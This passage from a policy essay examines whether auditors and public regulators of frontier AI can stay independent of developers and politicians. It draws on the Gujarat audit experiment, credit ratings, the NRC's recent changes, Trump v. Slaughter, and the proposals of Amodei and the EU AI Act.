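The most common objection is that an examiner who depends on a developer for money will not want to disappoint it. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

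Gujarat required many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly picked about half of the factories for a new system and left the others under the old one. For two years, the new system made several changes at once:

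- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians returned to some factories soon after the auditor's visit and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Technicians also took independent measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of the factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the legal limit.

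Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

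This is unusually strong evidence because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. But the changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The regulator could also punish factories that failed an honest audit, and without that power, truthful reports might have changed nothing.

Pollution is also far easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. A second technician who puts a probe in the same chimney can expect a similar reading, but two competent teams testing whether the same model will help with weapons may disagree because one found better prompts. An auditor who wanted to be lenient could therefore test less thoroughly instead of inventing a number, and a back-check might not reveal this.

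Credit ratings are closer to AI testing because they also depend on judgement. Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s borrowers have paid most of their fees. Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate securities built from thousands of home loans, and could switch to a rival if they expected a better rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

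These figures alone do not prove that the fees corrupted the ratings, because many people who received no fees also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. An older case better isolates the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

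### Making examiners more independent

The simplest reply from supporters of private verification is to license the verifiers, but Gujarat already licensed its auditors, so licensing is not enough. The prospect of losing its whole business doesn't always deter an auditor from approving bad reports either. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had clients all over the world when it approved Enron's misleading accounts, and it collapsed in 2002 after the scandal. Enron had paid it $52 million in 2000, which may have made the Andersen office that handled Enron very reluctant to object.

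Assigning examiners at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never adopted the system. AI poses an additional difficulty because only a few organisations can examine a frontier model well, and one that has studied a company's earlier models may find problems that a newcomer would miss. The government could preserve that knowledge by assigning each examiner to a company for several years before appointing a new one.

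Pooled fees break the link between what a developer pays and what examiners report about it. Each developer could pay a compulsory levy based on its revenue or computing power, and a public office would hire the examiners. This would be fairly easy to add to the FRONTIER Act. The industry could still lobby for a smaller levy, and pooling does not make a single standards body independent if developers control its board. The Council on Foreign Relations article therefore suggests that no industry money should pay for defining what counts as safe, and that companies should fund the shared testing equipment instead.

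Someone also has to check the examiners. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect accounting firms. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a second assessment to see whether it reproduced the first, a check similar to Gujarat's back-checks. An auditor of auditors can be compromised too. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired staff from the accounting board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

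Of these remedies, random assignment and pooled fees have the best evidence, although that evidence is for the Gujarat package as a whole. Both would cost developers little compared with training a model. A developer that accepted outside audits but insisted on choosing the auditor would therefore need a better reason than expense, such as that only one firm could keep its secrets safe.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

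Some outside evaluators already have unusual access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
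|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Veto over reports | None | The assessors publish independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | No general right announced | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. The companies' powers to redact are partly reasonable, because a report that explained how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. But readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. The FRONTIER Act would deal with this by giving officials the full report on request and letting them overrule excessive redactions. Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

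Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom governments station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar daily access but not the same authority. A bank cannot end the arrangement, and its examiners answer to an agency that can punish it, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. Even bank examiners can become too sympathetic to their hosts. A 2009 review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the New York Fed's supervisors were often too deferential to the firms they oversaw. The White House Accord, under which each company hires its own external auditor, does nothing to prevent such deference.

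The value of an outsider's approval depends on what the outsider could see. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes decisions. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level. The paper, which predates the embedded arrangements, recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's access to Anthropic may approach that level, depending on how many of the company's decisions its staff can examine.

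People from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Fathom and an AI insurance company helped write the paper, and some of these organisations would benefit from more auditing. The paper nevertheless recommends rules that would restrict auditors, such as disclosing financial ties and waiting before taking a job at a company they had audited. It also recommends that AI companies stop being auditors' main source of income where possible.

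According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state. Auditors have about a year to recruit people who can do the work, and many of the best candidates work for the developers they would audit.

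## Can a public regulator know enough and stay independent of industry and politicians?

A public agency that examined frontier models itself would recruit from the same small pool of people as the Illinois auditors, usually at lower pay. It would also answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to speed up or stop a release.

### Budgets, staff and pay

The main US office for testing frontier AI is a small unit of the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that a two-year loan raises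 this year's total to about $15 million.

| | US center | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus the loan | £66 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | About 125 in 2025, many of them not working on model safety |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand it by law |
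| Power to punish | None | None | Fines, and orders to withdraw a model |

Each developer under the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules would spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, over 300 times the US center's regular budget and about 40 times that of Britain's AI Security Institute. The comparison overstates the gap, because most of that money pays for computing power, and testing a model costs far less than making one. Staff numbers may be a fairer measure. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and will add more than 100 others. The planned addition alone is about as large as the technical staff the institute says it has.

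Most technical job offers at the British institute are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including an allowance for technical skills. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs at over $300,000 a year, not counting shares. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that testing specialists could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

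An agency can still find faults that developers miss. The British institute can't order a company to do anything, but OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities the institute found. Transformer notes that neither report lists any from the US center, although the center has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington and may have found problems that nobody published.

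### How to close the gap

A legal right to test unreleased models and read internal results would make an agency less dependent on developers' goodwill, but the agency would still need staff who could use that access. Congress lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and several other financial regulators pay more than the standard federal pay scale, which tops out just below $200,000, and could do the same for an AI agency. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, thinks the US center needs about $100 million a year, but his separate bill to make it permanent provides $20 million. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year in pay, benefits and support, $20 million would pay for 40 people and $100 million for 200, before any spending on computers.

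Developers could cover this cost through compulsory fees, as nuclear plants do for their regulator. But politicians who control the fees can still pressure the agency, as the White House has recently done in nuclear licensing.

Limits on later industry jobs are harder to design. Kratsios wants specialists to join the government for "tours of duty", which implies that many will go back to industry. A long ban on returning would deter them from joining, but without one they might favour future employers, as the patent examiners did. US law already bars officials from handling matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, but it can't stop them from hoping to work there later.

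Excluding people for their past jobs would be worse for expertise. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor left after three months. The British institute's leaders include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a similar rule there would remove much of its senior management.

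AI tools could help a small agency compare a safety framework with thousands of pages of test records, or try many ways around a safeguard overnight. But the companies it regulates make the best tools. An agency that used Claude to examine Anthropic's reports would rely on Anthropic to keep the service running and the agency's questions private. It would also have to trust that training had not biased Claude's assessments in Anthropic's favor, even by accident.

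The agency could test the tool for bias toward its maker by planting errors, for example 100 in the maker's reports and 100 similar ones in rivals' reports. If the tool finds 90 of the rivals' errors but only 70 of its maker's, the agency should not use it to review its maker. The agency could also compare several companies' models, or run freely downloadable ones on its own computers. However, planted errors test only for mistakes the staff already understand, so the agency would still need experts.

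### Trump v. Slaughter

Legislatures can protect an agency from politicians in several ways. They can give its leaders fixed terms, often staggered so that no president appoints all of them at once. They can forbid a president to remove a leader except for cause, such as neglect of duty. They can also give the agency its own income, so that it doesn't depend on a yearly budget vote.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended most of the protection regulators had against removal by the president. The Federal Trade Commission has five members with seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic members because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on June 29, 2026, the court ruled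 6–3 that the restriction on removal was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed it.

In the ruling, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. The court also thought that officials free of presidential control often become more dependent on Congress. In a dissent that Ballotpedia quotes, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution's text and history and the court's precedents let Congress limit the reasons for which officials can be removed.

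The Supreme Court majority left open whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is different. The court let a Fed governor stay in office the same day, according to the title of the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

Roberts's argument resembles social contract theory in that it traces an official's power back to the people. But presidents can also have a stake in a decision, for example if they have promised to open new reactors by a certain date. In such a case, an official whom the president can fire at will is a poor substitute for Locke's impartial judge.

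An agency that could stop the release of an AI model would almost certainly use executive power, so Congress probably can't prevent the president from firing the agency's head. Congress can still require the head to have relevant expertise, make the agency publish its reasons, or leave the final decision to a federal judge, whom a president can't fire.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

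In May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The next month, a year before the ruling, he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had spoken about the importance of the NRC's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*. At a meeting that summer, an Energy Department official told colleagues to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

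The NRC then lost many of its experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 people had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, as FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports. White House budget figures imply a workforce of about 2,800, so the net loss is around 15%. The NRC has meanwhile adopted or proposed several changes to its oversight:

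- Inspections: Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, describes a proposal to cut yearly inspection hours by 40%. Inspectors stationed at the plants would stay.
- Radiation: a July proposal would end the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and use fixed thresholds instead.
- Evidence: an October rule lets companies reuse data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments when they apply for a commercial licence.
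- Outside advice: a November rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that had doubts about the Detroit reactor in 1956. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains that the committee would no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years or have the right to a reply when it recommends a new rule. The committee's chairman supports the change.

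The October rule is more worrying because the data will come from a programme of experimental commercial reactors now overseen by the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that the department had cut over 750 pages from its safety orders for these reactors, about two-thirds of the text, and had shared the new orders with the companies but not the public. The department said that the changes would not jeopardise safety and that it would publish the orders later. The department therefore promotes these reactors, writes their safety rules and produces evidence for later licences, which partly reverses the 1974 split without an act of Congress.

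The NRC replies that it will still review every application independently. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* notes that the agency added wording to confirm that safety standards would not change. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has promised that there will be no "rubber-stamping". The headline of Acharya (2026), *'Independence does not mean isolation'*, sums up his defence of the agency. He thinks regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is rising quickly.

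None of this proves that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor, and an elected president may reasonably ask a slow agency to work faster. But POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) explains that the executive order enforces its deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover. Drug regulation offers some evidence about the effects of deadline pressure. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed some of their data. Because a colleague has already been fired and the specialists are leaving, NRC commissioners who approve a reactor quickly will struggle to convince outsiders that they did so only because it was safe.

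### Improvised rules for AI

No US law lets an agency license AI models. Instead, an order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence (Mondaq, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Senator Mark Warner called the order "watered-down", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought it balanced innovation and safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

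Ten days later, export controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to take both models offline for everyone, perhaps because it could not check every user's nationality. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and access returned the next day. OpenAI also made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its latest Sol model. Eastland and Cook report that both companies considered the government's actions excessive for the safety problems it had identified.

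Officials may have been right to worry, since these models could find and exploit serious software flaws, and Congress could not have passed a law in time. But their process was a poor substitute for a regulator. CAISI had tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, yet Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month. Anthropic was then suing the government over the Pentagon's ban. Without the test results, outsiders could not easily tell whether officials had acted because the models were dangerous or because they disliked the company.

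The center's staff now report informally to a White House office, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to transfer three senior officials there. These closer ties could bring the center more money and attention, but they could also make it easier for the White House to alter or suppress an unwelcome finding.

If reported talks about a government stake in OpenAI succeeded, the state would also become an owner. Suppose the government held 10% of an AI company worth $1 trillion. A safety delay that reduced the company's value by 3% would cost taxpayers $3 billion, 300 times the center's yearly budget. The government could also profit by delaying the company's rivals. The Minerals Management Service at least collected revenue from all oil companies, so it had no similar reason to prefer one. A tax on every developer could also give the public a share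 of AI profits, without giving the government a reason to favour one company.

### Amodei's agency and the EU's code

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator with clearer powers, like the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a computing threshold would have to pass outside tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Hassabis's industry-funded body would instead start with voluntary reviews. According to Axios, Altman prefers a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

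Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, extends the idea to models that have not reached the public. Diario TI describes the main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release.
- Every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
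- A much more capable model could not help build the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- An agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds, and it could stop models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

States could adopt stricter laws, and complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports both points but doubts that the required risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them.

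This plan's main advantage over safety frameworks is that it would take the decision about acceptable risk away from developers. But Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, and CAISSI has a very small budget and no permanent director. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) quotes a more basic objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so dangerous work might continue "with a stamp of approval". This objection would apply to any system of case-by-case approval, even one with excellent staff.

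In the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legislators set general duties for developers of the most capable models, who must test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but Meta, which refused, must show in another way that it meets the duties. The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

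| | Amodei's outline | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk | A qualified agency, through thresholds | Developers propose a level and justify it; the AI Office can object |
| Who writes the technical standard | Not settled | Independent chairs, with developers taking part |
| Who tests | Agencies or licensed private bodies | Developers and outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own tests |
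| When the regulator can stop a model | Before training, internal use or release | Mainly once it is on the market |
| Political control | The president could probably dismiss the agency's head | The AI Office answers to the Commission |

Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that developers had privileged access to the drafting of the code. Developers attended special workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups had fewer chances to influence the text. The Commission had announced these workshops openly. It justified them by saying the code was mainly meant for developers, and it promised to give the other participants minutes. The Act also lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code, while civil society may only "support the process". The open announcement and promised minutes are a good answer to a charge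 of secrecy, but they don't address the complaint that developers had more influence.

The AI Office both enforces the Act and promotes the development and use of AI in Europe. It is also less independent of politicians than an agency whose head is protected from dismissal. But it can start from developers' documents and fine developers for breaches, which requires less knowledge than deciding in advance whether each model is safe enough to train.

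### The danger of a powerful regulator

A government that could stop any frontier model could reward friendly companies, punish critics, or refuse approval until a company dropped a privacy safeguard. This worry is realistic because the California court found that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic mainly to punish public criticism. Amodei thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust entirely to either governments or companies. He would limit the power to block models to a few specified dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

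Courts can overturn an abuse of power, but often too late. Anthropic waited almost six months for the California ruling, whereas the June export controls lasted less than three weeks. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge would be independent of the president, which is an advantage after Trump v. Slaughter.

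However, the draft requires that the model pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. Officials may not be able to prove that a disaster is imminent until it is too late to prevent it. Congress could instead let an agency stop a model for two weeks on weaker evidence and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After Amodei published his much stricter outline six weeks later, Bullock pointed out that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had backed, and predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws. Anthropic could prove him wrong by supporting a bill that matches the outline.

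If an agency published the reasons for its decisions, courts, rival companies and voters could better judge whether it had treated everyone alike. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuse compares a bad licensing system to one in which an engineer never learns why an inspector rejected a bridge. Some details would have to stay secret because they could help attackers, but the agency could publish its conclusion and general method while giving the full record to the developer and a judge. Amodei also proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, which could help a small company challenge a technical finding.

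Legislators can examine a regulator's work as a whole, which a court deciding one case usually can't. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the NRC to justify its overhaul of 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, and to say what evidence would make it restore a safety requirement it had removed. As members of the minority party, they could not force the NRC to answer. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and be able to issue subpoenas. But a legislator can also use this power to help a donor whose model an agency has blocked, so the public needs to see what legislators ask the agency to do.
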